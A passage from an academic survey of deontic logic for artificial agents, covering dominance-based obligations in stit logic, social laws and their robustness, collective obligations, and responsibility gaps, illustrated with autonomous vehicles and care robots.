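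We can also derive an obligation to wait from dominance if we choose different values. Suppose only safety counts, so a crash is worth 0 and every other history is worth 1. Waiting then gives 1 whatever b does, while going gives 0 if b goes and 1 if b waits. Waiting dominates, so a ought to wait and thereby ensure there is no crash. The same reasoning applies to b, so if both do what they ought, neither gets across.

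So whether agent a ought to avoid a crash depends on whether the modeller counts a's time as well as its safety. Someone who derives obligations from values has to defend that choice on grounds outside the logic.

### Objections from Horty's reviewers

McNamara's main objection is that dominance produces far too few obligations. Suppose someone has to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. At every junction, another driver could run a red light and kill him. On that history he would have done better to stay at home, so driving does not dominate staying at home and, on the dominance account, he has no obligation to keep the appointment. Other people could interfere with most of our obligations in this way.

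The modeller could leave out the reckless choices, but then the model would no longer cover everything the other drivers can do. Probabilities would solve the problem, but McNamara observes that we have no numerical probabilities in such cases and still know what to do. He accepts that Horty may be right about agents who have no idea what others will do. But he objects that we are rarely so ignorant, and that nobody has explained what we rely on instead.

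In Horty's defence, dominance gives a minimum set of obligations that theories using more information can add to. Suppose that we have probabilities, that they do not depend on a's choice, and that every outcome has some chance of occurring. An act that strongly dominates another then has the higher expected value. An act with the highest expected value is therefore always optimal in Horty's sense, and whatever a ought to do by dominance, it also ought to do by expected utility. A vehicle's designer can rely on these few obligations without estimating any probabilities, but will need more than dominance to settle other choices.

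Bartha objects to giving each history a single value for everyone. In the gambling case, a's win is the bookmaker's loss. If both count equally, every history is equally good, and the example no longer refutes the Meinong/Chisholm analysis. Bartha suggests repairing the example by replacing the bet with a decision to allow research that might bring cheap energy to everyone or cause a nuclear disaster.

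Bartha argues more generally that a single value leaves no room for conflicts between what is good for each agent and what is good for all. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting dominates when actions are ranked by the agent's own payoff, but cooperating dominates when they are ranked by the sum of the payoffs. Bartha would let the ranking of histories vary from one agent to another and allow rankings that leave some histories uncompared.

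Each agent's dominance order can easily use that agent's own ranking, but this changes what "ought" means. If we rank histories by a's own payoffs, O_a describes what serves a's interests, and many people would not call this an obligation. Anyone who wants to derive *moral* obligations from values needs values that already take everyone into account.

McNamara also finds it strange that an act may fail to be "as good as" itself. If an act K may lead to a history worth 1 or one worth 0 in the same state, then K ≼ K is false. The objection is mostly about wording. The relation means that one act is *sure* to do at least as well as the other, and an act that depends on luck is not sure to do as well as itself on another occasion. Since K ≺ K is false for every act, the definition of optimal choices works as intended.

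Luck causes a related problem. Suppose that new tyres are worth 7 on a dry road and 3 on ice, and worn tyres are worth 6 and 1. New tyres are better in either weather. But if no agent chooses the weather, both kinds of weather belong to the same state, and neither choice dominates, since new tyres on ice are worth less than worn tyres on a dry road. New tyres dominate only if we treat nature as an agent that chooses the weather.

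McNamara also objects to stit's requirement that an agent guarantee the outcome, which caused trouble earlier when a's brakes might fail. If a gust of wind could have deflected a bullet, then according to stit the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". The requirement also affects how prohibitions must be worded. At the bridge, a alone never sees to a crash, so a rule against *seeing to* a crash forbids nothing. To forbid going, the rule has to require a to see to it that there is *no* crash.

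### Obligations without values

On the opposing view, a logic of obligation should not contain values at all. Van Berkel and Lyon give two reasons: moral problems often resist measurement, and every way of assigning utilities brings its own puzzles. In their models, each agent has a set of ideal histories at each moment, and O_a p is true if p is true on all of them. The conditions on this set amount to the ones that Rong and Ding impose:

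- The ideal histories all run through the moment in question.
- There is at least one.
- A choice that contains one ideal history contains only ideal histories.
- The set is the same whichever history through the moment comes about.

The third condition requires the ideal histories to form whole choices, so we can think of the set as a list of allowed acts. Rong and Ding defend the fourth condition by arguing that agent a cannot tell which of these histories it is on, so it would be unreasonable to give it different duties on different ones.

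Several axioms follow. Whatever is settled is obligatory (□p → O_a p). If agent a ought to see to p, then a is able to see to p (O_a p → ◇[a]p). If every choice by a that guarantees p also guarantees q, and a ought to see to p, then a ought to see to q (□([a]p → [a]q) → (O_a p → O_a q)).

Van Berkel and Lyon prove that this logic is sound and complete both for their models without utilities and for models where obligations come from utilities by dominance, so the same formulas are valid in both kinds of model.

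For any list of allowed acts, we can assign each history one point for every agent whose act on it is allowed. If an agent a switches from a forbidden act to an allowed one while the others' acts stay the same, the value goes up by exactly 1. Allowed acts therefore dominate forbidden ones, and no allowed act dominates another. The optimal acts are exactly the allowed acts, so the two models agree on every obligation. Conversely, when there are finitely many choices, we can list the optimal acts of a utility model as the allowed ones.

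The bridge example suggests that the dispute is not empty. Suppose that b has priority, so that a may only wait and b may only go. The points are 1 for h1, 0 for h2, 2 for h3 and 1 for h4. By dominance, a ought to wait and b ought to go, as the rule requires. But the crash, h1, gets more points than h2, where a crosses safely out of turn. The points are therefore not a plausible measure of how good the histories are. They reproduce the obligations but don't explain them, and explaining obligations was the main reason for starting from values.

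The two approaches also handle time differently. Horty assigns values to whole histories, but van Berkel and Lyon let the value change from one moment of a history to the next, and they argue that restricting values to 1 and 0 causes problems once time is added. Anne's case shows the kind of problem to expect. A list of allowed acts for each moment avoids it, because the list for the moment when she is at home can contain "call".

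### Violations and explicit norms

An older way to do without values is to add a basic sentence for wrongdoing. Let v_a mean that a is violating a rule. In the style of Alan Ross Anderson, who reduced deontic logic to the logic of necessity in the 1950s, we can define

O_a p as □(¬v_a → p),

which means that p is true on every history where a commits no violation. For this to work like a list of allowed acts, it must be possible for a to avoid a violation, ◇¬v_a, and whether a commits one must depend on its own choice, v_a → [a]v_a. Anderson and Omar Moore also required that a violation be possible, since a rule that nobody can break has no purpose.

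With this *violation constant*, obligations can be expressed without a separate operator, and tools for other logics can handle them. For example, the ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬v_a means that a can avoid violations forever. Rong and Ding note that Emiliano Lorini used such formulas to express obligations that extend over time. However, a single constant treats all violations alike. To distinguish minor violations from serious ones, the designer needs several constants and a ranking of them, which reintroduces something like values.

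*Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents the rules themselves, unlike a list of allowed acts or a violation constant. A norm is a pair (x, y), read "if x, then y is obligatory". It produces the obligation y when we supply the fact x, but is itself neither true nor false. At the bridge, the norm (b has priority, a waits) yields "a waits" when we supply "b has priority", and nothing otherwise.

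The simplest version of the logic has three rules for deriving further norms:

- Strengthening the input: from (x, y), infer (x ∧ z, y).
- Weakening the output: from (x, y), infer (x, z) if y implies z.
- Combining outputs: from (x, y) and (x, z), infer (x, y ∧ z).

Stronger versions add more rules. One of them, *cumulative transitivity*, lets us infer (x, z) from (x, y) and (x ∧ y, z), so obligations can trigger further norms. We decide separately whether to include it, whereas with conditional obligation based on a betterness order, the semantics determines which kind of detachment is valid.

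In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go to help his neighbours (g). He ought to tell them he is coming (t) if he goes, and not to tell them if he doesn't. The norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), and the fact is ¬g. With cumulative transitivity, the first two norms give (⊤, t), so he ought both to tell them and not to tell them. Without it, the outputs are g and ¬t, which are consistent, but combining them creates an unintended obligation to go without telling them.

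Makinson and van der Torre therefore added the constraint that we keep as many norms as we can without producing an output that contradicts the facts. Since he is not going, we set (⊤, g) aside and conclude that he ought not to tell them. By the same method, the owner of the forbidden dog ought to put up a sign.

Explicit norms make it easy to see where an obligation comes from and what happens when a legislator repeals a rule. But a list of norms does not cover unforeseen cases or show whether the norms are good. A defender of values can accept that norms produce obligations but hold that values justify the norms. Giving b priority is a sensible rule because it leads to h3, where both vehicles get across. Under this compromise, obligations follow from values only indirectly, through the choice of rules.

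### Where the values come from

Engineers face a version of the dispute when they write the values down. They often model a learning machine as acting in a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, the acts available in each, the probability that an act leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The machine learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each state, by trying to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

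Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate a machine's mission from its obligations. Their example is a home care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. The robot is rewarded for finishing these tasks quickly. But breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee.

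In the probabilistic stit logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an obligation is what holds under acts with the highest expected utility. The robot's obligations should therefore come from a second, hidden reward, but such a reward may not exist. Researchers have shown that some requirements in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of histories, match no reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state. Makarova and Abbas use a different logic for probabilities, and neither language can express everything the other can. They suspect that the result carries over, but nobody has proved it.

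If it does carry over, the values must attach to whole histories, as in Horty's theory. We then need a criterion for which histories get high values, and for requirements like the robot's, that criterion would be a logical formula stating what should happen. This leads to a circle:

1. What is obligatory is what is true on the best histories.
2. The best histories are those with the highest value.
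3. The highest values go to the histories that satisfy the formula for what is obligatory.

Makarova and Abbas conclude that the utility for obligations then seems unnecessary, which conflicts with stit logic's basic idea of deriving obligations from utilities. The points we assigned to the bridge histories are a small example of the same circularity, because we derived them from the rule they were supposed to support.

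The argument works only when the values have no other source. In the miners puzzle, the value of an outcome is the number of survivors, which we can count without knowing what anyone ought to do. An independent quantity is much harder to find for rules of privacy, courtesy or right of way. The derived obligations may also be correct despite the circularity. But step 3 already contains them, so a designer might as well use the formula directly, as Makarova and Abbas do in their learning algorithm, which maximises the mission reward subject to the formula.

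### Testing the theories with "ought implies can"

Most philosophers accept that an agent ought to do only what it can do, but they disagree about what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes ten readings of the principle. The table gives the five that matter most here, each with an obligation for agent *a* that it would exclude.

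| Reading of "can" | If O_a p, then | Excluded obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical possibility | ¬O_a¬p | to stop, when a also ought not to stop |
| Actual possibility | ◇p | to stop, after the brakes have failed |
| Ability | ◇[a]p | that exactly one vehicle crosses |
| Violability | ◇¬p | that there is a crash or there is not |
| Control | ◇[a]p ∧ ◇[a]¬p | that there is no crash |

Three of the other five readings are close to these. One requires that a be able to refrain from seeing to p, which by the axioms of stit is equivalent to violability. Another requires that p and ¬p both be possible, and a third requires both this and ability. The last two readings are weaker and normative, saying only that a *ought* to be in a position to meet its obligations.

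Horty's theory implies the ability reading, because if O_a p is true, every optimal choice guarantees p, and with finitely many choices at least one is optimal. Logical and actual possibility follow from ability. The theory does not imply violability, because by Horty's definition everyone ought to see to whatever is settled. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore define a narrower obligation, O_a p ∧ ◇¬p, just as dstit narrows cstit.

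The control reading is too strong for safety rules because it excludes the duty a designer would most want to impose, which is to prevent a crash. Vehicle a can ensure that there is no crash but cannot ensure that there is one, so on this reading it could not have this duty.

To adopt a reading *weaker* than ability, we need the models without utilities. Horty looks for the best histories only among those that run through the present moment, so whatever is consistent with a's obligations is also actually possible, and the first two readings coincide. If we instead lay down the ideal histories directly, we can impose the conditions on them one at a time:

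- There is at least one ideal history. This gives logical possibility.
- The ideal histories also run through the present moment. This gives actual possibility.
- Some choice at this moment also contains only ideal histories. This gives ability.

With only the first condition, a vehicle whose brakes have failed still ought to stop at the sign. If we drop all three conditions but require the set of ideal histories to consist of whole choices, we get the stronger of the normative readings, O_a p → O_a◇[a]p. A vehicle that ought to stop then ought to be able to stop, which is a reasonable maintenance requirement. The formula is also valid in Horty's theory, but it adds nothing there because a vehicle that ought to stop always can.

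McNamara makes a similar complaint about "ought to be". It is now settled that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be so. Horty's operator Op cannot express this, because the children die on every history that is still open. McNamara adds that a utilitarian does not need the restriction to open histories. If some pain is inevitable, we may have to hurt Jones to prevent something worse, and it can still be true that nobody ought to suffer.

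This shows that values themselves do not limit what ought to be to what is possible. We could compare the open histories with better ones that are no longer open and say that the best of them all ought to have come about. The limit is stricter for what an agent ought to *do*, because dominance ranks only the acts available to the agent. A designer who wants the vehicle's records to show a violation when its brakes fail at a stop sign therefore has to state the obligation to stop separately.

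## Obligation and responsibility among several agents

So far, each obligation to see to something has fallen on a single agent, but at the bridge the most obvious duty falls on both vehicles jointly. The average of their payoffs is 0 at h1, 2.5 at h2 and h3, and 1 at h4. Together, a and b can bring about any of these outcomes. If we use these averages as the values of the histories, the pair ought to see to it that exactly one vehicle goes.

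Yet dominance gives neither vehicle a duty to go or to wait. If b waits, the pair does better when a goes (2.5 against 1), but if b goes, the pair does better when a waits (2.5 against 0). The same holds for b with the roles reversed. Each vehicle therefore meets its own obligations whatever it does, even if the two crash.

Dividing the pair's duty equally does not ensure that exactly one vehicle goes, because neither vehicle can guarantee this alone. Each can guarantee that there is no crash, but if both must do so, both wait forever. Any fixed rule that gives both vehicles the same instruction leads to h1 or h4, so a working rule must treat them differently.

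### Acting in someone's interest

In *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, Kooi and Tamminga (2008) study obligations of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that p", which specify both who acts and whose interests count. An outcome's value for F is the average payoff of F's members. One choice by G is at least as good as another if it is at least as good for F whatever the agents outside G do. As in Horty's theory, G ought to see to it that p exactly when all of G's optimal choices guarantee p.

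In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, so the average is 2.

| Who acts | In whose interest | What ought to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | a | a defects |
| a | b | a cooperates |
| a | a and b | a cooperates |
| a and b together | a and b | both cooperate |
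| a and b together | a | a defects and b cooperates |

A *moral conflict* occurs when two such obligations cannot both be met. Agent a's own obligations conflict, since it ought to defect in its own interest and cooperate in the common interest. Its obligation to defect in its own interest also conflicts with the pair's obligation to cooperate in the interest of both.

These conflicts come from using two different interests. With one acting group and one interest, Kooi and Tamminga's logic rules out conflict. When there are finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, and any optimal choice meets all the group's obligations at once.

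The obligations of two groups can conflict even when both groups serve the same interest. Suppose it takes two robots to carry a patient on a stretcher. Robot b can help either a or c, and a and c can each be ready or not. Robots a and b can guarantee that the patient is carried only by a being ready and b helping a, so this is what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, b and c ought to see to it that b helps c. All three robots act only in the patient's interest, but b cannot meet both obligations.

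Such a conflict requires two groups that overlap without either containing the other. If they have no members in common, independence of agents guarantees that both can do what they ought. If one group contains the other, we can start with an optimal choice by the larger group and replace the smaller group's part with one that dominates it. The resulting choice is at least as good for the larger group, so some choice is optimal for both groups. A designer who assigns robots to overlapping teams therefore needs a rule for which team takes priority, even if every team has the same goal.

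### Duties that depend on what others do

What an agent may do can also depend on what the others do. In its own interest, a may go given that b waits, because no other act would then be better for a. Likewise, b may wait given that a goes. A combination of acts is a Nash equilibrium exactly if each agent's act is permitted in this sense, given the acts of the others, so the acts at h2 form an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, and by defecting, the pair violates its duty to cooperate.

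Conditional duties do not combine as we might expect. Suppose that b cooks dinner and a brings the wine, without consulting each other. The values for both of them are:

| | White wine | Red wine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fish** | 4 | 3 |
| **Meat** | 1 | 2 |

Suppose agent *a* brings white or red wine and agent *b* cooks fish or meat. Fish is better whichever wine *a* brings, so *b* ought to cook fish. Given that *b* cooks fish, *a* ought to bring white wine. But it does not follow that *a* ought to bring white wine unconditionally, since red would be better if *b* cooked meat. Dominance takes into account everything *b* can do, including what *b* ought not to do, so *a* cannot rely on *b* to meet *b*'s obligation.

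### Doing one's part

Together, a and b ought to serve fish with white wine. Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish an agent's *individual* obligations from its *member* obligations, which it has as part of a group. Agent a has no individual obligation to bring white wine, but it has a member obligation to do so because this is its part in what the group ought to do. At the bridge, even member obligations don't determine what each vehicle should do, because the pair can meet its obligation in two ways, one in which a goes and one in which a waits.

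Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, apply collective obligations more narrowly. They hold that agents share a moral obligation only if each can look at the situation from the group's point of view and is, at least in general, able to work out what the group should do. On their account, a group can have such an obligation even if none of its members has a duty to contribute. The dominance definition, by contrast, gives obligations to any set of agents with choices and values, including two vehicles that each have software representing only their own route. For such vehicles, it is safer to read "the pair ought to" as a standard for the designers.

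Tamminga and Duijf (2017), in *Collective Obligations, Group Plans and Individual Actions*, propose that group members close the gap by designing and publicly adopting a plan. They characterise when such a plan coordinates the members successfully. It may leave them some freedom, but every combination of acts it allows must meet the group's obligation. At the bridge, only two plans do this, "a goes and b waits" and "a waits and b goes". A plan that let either vehicle decide for itself would allow a crash or a standstill.

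Adopting a plan also changes the decision each member faces. Suppose the vehicles adopt "a goes and b waits", and each can rely on the other to follow it. For a, only h2 and h4 remain, so going is better. For b, only h1 and h2 remain, so waiting is better. Each vehicle now has an individual duty that dominance did not give it before.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a plan to cooperate gives each agent the same assurance that the other will cooperate, but each still gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A plan can therefore solve a coordination problem without solving a motivation problem. It also creates a new risk, because a drives onto the bridge more confidently than before even if b never received the message.

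### Laws that remove acts

Vehicles that meet for the first time may have no chance to make a plan, so someone has to lay down a rule in advance. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules for artificial agents in the 1990s and called them *social laws*. *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) brings them into ATL. A social law consists of a goal and a list of acts that particular agents may not perform in particular states. The list must leave every agent at least one act in every state. We delete the forbidden acts from the game and check whether the goal always holds in what remains. If it does, the law is *effective*. Two further problems are *feasibility*, deciding whether an effective law exists, and *synthesis*, finding one.

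In the repeated game at the bridge, both vehicles start in state s0, where neither has crossed. The law "b gives way" forbids b to go in s0. Then either a goes, which leads to s1, or neither goes, which leads back to s0. A crash is no longer reachable, so the law is effective for the goal "no crash". The law must name one of the vehicles because it can only forbid acts of single agents, not the combination "both go".

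Effectiveness is not the only thing that matters. The table compares four arrangements at s0.

| Rule for s0 | Can there be a crash? | Can a force its own crossing? | Can b force its own crossing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | yes | no | no |
| b may not go | no | yes | no |
| Neither may go | no | no | no |
| b may not go, and a may not wait | no | yes | yes |

The third rule requires each vehicle to guarantee that there is no crash, which keeps both at s0 forever. The second rule, "b gives way", lets vehicle a cross, but it also lets a block b by waiting forever. Without a law, neither vehicle can permanently stop the other from crossing. The fourth rule prevents such blocking by making a go first, after which b can cross too.

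The fourth rule leaves agent a with no choice at s0. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue for the law that changes the existing situation as little as possible, since agents are more likely to accept it. If the goal is only to prevent a crash, this favours "b gives way", which removes a single act. If b must also be able to get across, removing a second act is justified. The principle of least change can therefore help us choose between laws only after we have stated everything the law is meant to achieve.

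### When some agents disobey

Deleting an act from a model does not stop a real vehicle from performing it. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) lists several reasons why an agent may break a law: it may not have received a message about the law, it may gain from breaking it, or it may be something like a computer virus. One remedy is to make obedience serve each agent's own interests. The law "b gives way" does this if b expects a to go, since b then gets 2 by waiting and 0 by going. Penalties are another, but violations may be hard to detect and agents in another country may be hard to punish.

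Since some disobedience is likely in any case, Ågotnes and colleagues ask how much of it a law can survive. They define three measures:

- A coalition is *sufficient* if the goal holds whenever all its members obey, whether or not the others do.
- A coalition is *necessary* if the goal holds only when all its members obey.
- The *resilience* of a law is the largest number k such that the goal still holds if any k agents or fewer disobey.

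In one example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Person a needs the printer and a computer, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a computer, and d needs only a scanner. The law says that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn. The goal is for each person to repeatedly get everything they need.

Both a and b must obey, because either could keep the printer forever. Their obedience is not enough, since c and d could keep both scanners. The coalitions {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are sufficient, but the resilience is 0 because the law fails if a alone disobeys. If a leaves, any two of the remaining three are enough and the resilience is 1. If all four people stay but each needs only a computer, the resilience is 2.

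Ågotnes and colleagues use models in which one agent acts at a time, but we can apply the same measures to the bridge. Under "b gives way", b's obedience is both necessary and sufficient to prevent a crash, so the resilience is 0. Under "neither may go", either vehicle's obedience is enough, so the resilience is 1. The second law is more robust, but it leaves both vehicles stuck if they obey it. A designer who wants both progress and protection against disobedience needs an alternative to these two laws, such as fitting a with a sensor and requiring a to stop if b starts to move.

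Deciding whether a coalition is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, because obedience by agents outside the coalition can defeat the goal. If the goal is that something be *possible*, another agent's obedience may remove the only path to it. Extra obedience cannot defeat a goal that concerns all paths, such as "there is never a crash", because it only removes paths. It is then enough to check the case where only the coalition obeys, which takes polynomial time.

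Disobedience can also be a sign that the law is wrong. If a breaks down in front of the bridge, the law "b gives way" keeps b waiting for a vehicle that cannot move. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforcement system that first assesses the type of disobedience. It sanctions some violations but also records them as reasons to reform the norm. It sanctions trolls too, but does not count their violations as reasons for reform.

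### Granting and revoking acts

A social law removes acts before the game begins. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that add or remove acts within a formula, so that we can compare abilities before and after the change. [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after the agents in A gain the act α in every state where φ is true, and [φ : α → A]⁻ψ means that ψ is true after they lose α in those states. If a removal would leave an agent with no acts in some state, the agent keeps all its acts there.

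For the rule "b gives way", we can write

[¬"a is across" : go → b]⁻ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F"a is across".

This is true at s0, although ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F"a is across" on its own is false there. Galimullin and colleagues prove that removals can express social laws in general. The translation is direct when a law's conditions are formulas, but when the law lists individual states, we must first give each state its own label.

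An example with two robots illustrates both operators. The robots carry an oxygen tank around a circuit of three places: a salon, a balcony and the room of a man called Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. The first robot can go left or right, but the second can only go left, so they can reach Bob's room from the salon only through the balcony, which is too warm for the tank. If the second robot gains the ability to go right, they can reach Bob's room in one step. If the first robot also loses the ability to go left everywhere except in Bob's room, the tank cannot cross the balcony on its way to Bob.

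This works only because the model already specifies where every combination of acts would lead, including acts not yet available to an agent. The logic can therefore be used to compare changes the modeller has foreseen, but not to predict what a new skill will do. Model checking still takes polynomial time, as for ATL, but deciding whether there is a sequence of updates below a given size that achieves a goal is NP-complete.

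A second version of the logic adds knowledge. Agents know which acts they have, so an update can also give them information. Suppose the second robot cannot tell the salon from Bob's room, and the first cannot tell the salon from the balcony. If the second gains the act of going right only in the salon, and the first learns the condition too, both can work out when they are in the salon and so know that they should go right. If b's controller unlocks the act of going exactly when a is across, b learns where a is from whether it can go.

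### Two ways to be responsible for a crash

Suppose now that both vehicles have gone and crashed. There are two common ways to say who was responsible:

- Vehicle a *saw to* the crash if its choice guaranteed the crash and the crash was not already settled: [a dstit]"crash".
- Vehicle a *could have prevented* the crash if the crash happened and a had a choice that guaranteed there would be none: "crash" ∧ ◇[a]"no crash".

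Neither vehicle saw to the crash, but each could have prevented it by waiting. The pair satisfies both definitions.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a case with the opposite result. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose both refuse at the same time, and the prisoner later proves innocent. Each refusal guaranteed the execution, so the board and the governor each saw to it. Neither could have prevented it, since the execution would still have gone ahead with support from only one of them.

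The first definition does not count the drivers of the crash as responsible, and the second leaves out two officials who each made the execution certain. We could hold an agent responsible if it meets either definition, which gives plausible results in both cases. Ramírez Abarca instead distinguishes *active* from *passive* responsibility and sets a higher standard for the active kind. The agent must have guaranteed the result and have been able to guarantee the opposite: [a]p ∧ ◇[a]¬p. Since [a]p implies p, any agent who is actively responsible in this sense could also have prevented the result. The board and the governor are then neither actively nor passively responsible, which seems too lenient.

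His versions with knowledge are more useful for the crash. An agent is passively responsible with knowledge if p is true, the agent knows that it is not preventing p, and it could knowingly have prevented p. This adds the harm to the earlier formula for recklessness. Two vehicles both satisfy the definition if their software represents the risk of going.

### Gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov use the second definition and study two ways it can fail to single out one agent. A *responsibility gap* occurs when something bad happens and nobody is responsible, and *diffusion* occurs when more than one agent is responsible. The crash is a case of diffusion, which matters because each vehicle's owner can blame the other.

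Whether there is a responsibility gap or diffusion depends on how we describe the harm. At h1, both vehicles are responsible for the crash, but neither is responsible for the failure to have exactly one of them go, because neither could have guaranteed that exactly one would go. Neither vehicle saw to that failure, either.

A responsibility gap can close if agents act in a fixed order and each sees the earlier acts. An agent is then responsible if, given what the earlier agents had done, it had an act that would have prevented the harm whatever the later agents did. If a decides before b, then b can always do the opposite of a, so b alone is responsible whenever both go or neither does. Both are still responsible for the crash. An order can never remove diffusion, because any act that would have prevented the harm when everyone chose at once would still prevent it.

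The order in which agents choose can also affect who is responsible. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. Each picks a red, white or blue costume, and the team is disqualified because all three colours differ. If they picked at the same time, nobody could have prevented this. If Ann picked first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann picked last, only she is responsible, because the two men could not have ensured a match without her. In the clemency case, no order removes the responsibility gap. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have saved him alone.

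Each additional agent with two possible acts doubles the size of a table of outcomes, so Jiang and Naumov instead describe the acceptable outcomes with a propositional formula. They then determine how hard it is to check a formula and an order for these faults.

| Property to check | Complexity | Form of the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No diffusion | Π₂-complete | for every x there is a y |
| No gap | Π₃-complete | for every x there is a y such that for every z |
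| Neither | Π₂-complete | for every x there is a y |

By the definition, ruling out a gap means showing that for every bad outcome, some agent had an act that would have avoided harm whatever the later response. Ruling out diffusion means showing that for every bad outcome and every two agents, at least one of the two had no such act, so that for each of its acts, some later response would have led to harm.

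Surprisingly, checking for both faults is easier than checking for a gap alone. If exactly one agent is responsible for each bad outcome, that agent's act must settle whether the outcome is bad, since otherwise a later agent could still have prevented the harm and would be responsible too. Later acts therefore make no difference, so a single good continuation is enough to show that the agent could have prevented the harm. In a procedure without either fault, every path to a bad outcome thus has a point where one agent alone decides the result. Which agent that is may depend on what the others did before.

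An agent can be able to prevent a harm without being at fault for it. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. Under their definition, the uncle was responsible because he could have driven on, and the lorry driver was not responsible. If the model included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, he might also have been able to prevent the collision.

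A social law specifies who must act to prevent the crash, which the definition leaves out. Under the law "b gives way", both vehicles could still have prevented the crash, but only b broke a rule, so we can blame b. However, Tamminga and Hindriks note that an agent that fails in its duty may have an excuse. If b's brakes failed, we would have to ask whether the people who maintained them are to blame. Jiang and Naumov think that, in any case, owners and manufacturers should probably be held responsible at present for what their artificial agents do.

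## Checking what an artificial agent ought to do

Before running an agent, an engineer can work out what it ought to do by writing an ethical code as a set of premises and proving which obligations follow. Another way is to compute the obligations from a model of the agent that includes the values guiding its choices.

### Proving obligations from a code

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed the first method in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005). They turned Horty's logic into proof rules that a computer can apply, using axioms by Yuko Murakami for the part of the logic without time or conditional obligations. Shea-Blymyer notes that Murakami considered this part essentially the same as standard deontic logic, with the same paradoxes.

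One example is an intensive-care unit where two robots each look after one patient. One patient is on life support, and the other needs an expensive drug for severe pain. Under some of the ethical codes considered, a robot would switch off the life support or withhold the drug. A program assumes each code in turn and tries to prove that the best outcome follows. The proof succeeds for only one code.

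People had to supply most of the ethics by hand, as premises stating what each code requires of each robot and how good or bad each combination of acts would be. Agents can break their obligations, so we can derive an outcome from a code only if we also assume that the robots do what they ought to.

In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello propose that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. If the premises are true, such a robot never does anything its ethical code forbids. But it does nothing when it fails to find a proof, and in a hospital inaction may be the worst option.

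The 2005 system has one logic built in, whereas LogiKEy, a method by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, lets the user change the logic. The user defines a deontic logic within higher-order logic, as Meder did for stit, and general-purpose provers and model finders can then work with it. According to Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, users can experiment with the logic, the ethical or legal theory and the concrete examples together. If a theory gives a bad verdict, they can try it in another logic to see whether the theory or the logic is responsible. If a model finder finds a model of the premises, the code is at least consistent.

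Farjami adds new versions of input/output logic to LogiKEy. Suppose a car has the norms "if there is a pedestrian on the crossing, stop" and "if the light is green, drive on", and both conditions are true. Under the usual rule for combining outputs, the car ought to both stop and drive on. Some of Farjami's systems leave out this rule, so the two outputs remain separate and produce no contradiction. The car still needs a way to decide between them.

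Bringsjord's group later developed richer proof systems. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* presents one of them, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Researchers have used its dialects to formalise reasoning about false beliefs and about giving in to temptation.

### Traffic rules as obligations

Rules for real machines usually come in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a computer can reason about them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division. RSS is a set of rules intended to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, revised the translation. Both papers use Horty's theory, under the name *Dominance Act Utilitarianism*, together with a standard language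 for time. They translate four of the six rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- To change lanes, you do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

For the first rule, let h mean that a hits the car ahead. The rule could be O_a¬h, "a ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead", or O_a¬[a dstit]h, "a ought to see to it that it does not deliberately see to a hit". Once a collision is unavoidable, the first formula is false, because a cannot have a duty it cannot meet, but the second is trivially true, because no agent deliberately sees to what is already settled.

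The second version is very lenient. A car that follows much too closely does not break the rule, because the car ahead may never brake and so a collision is not guaranteed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas see some advantage in this, because hardly any single choice can guarantee that there will *never* be a collision. They would have a faster, lower-level controller avoid collisions from moment to moment. But then most of the safety comes from that controller rather than from the rule.

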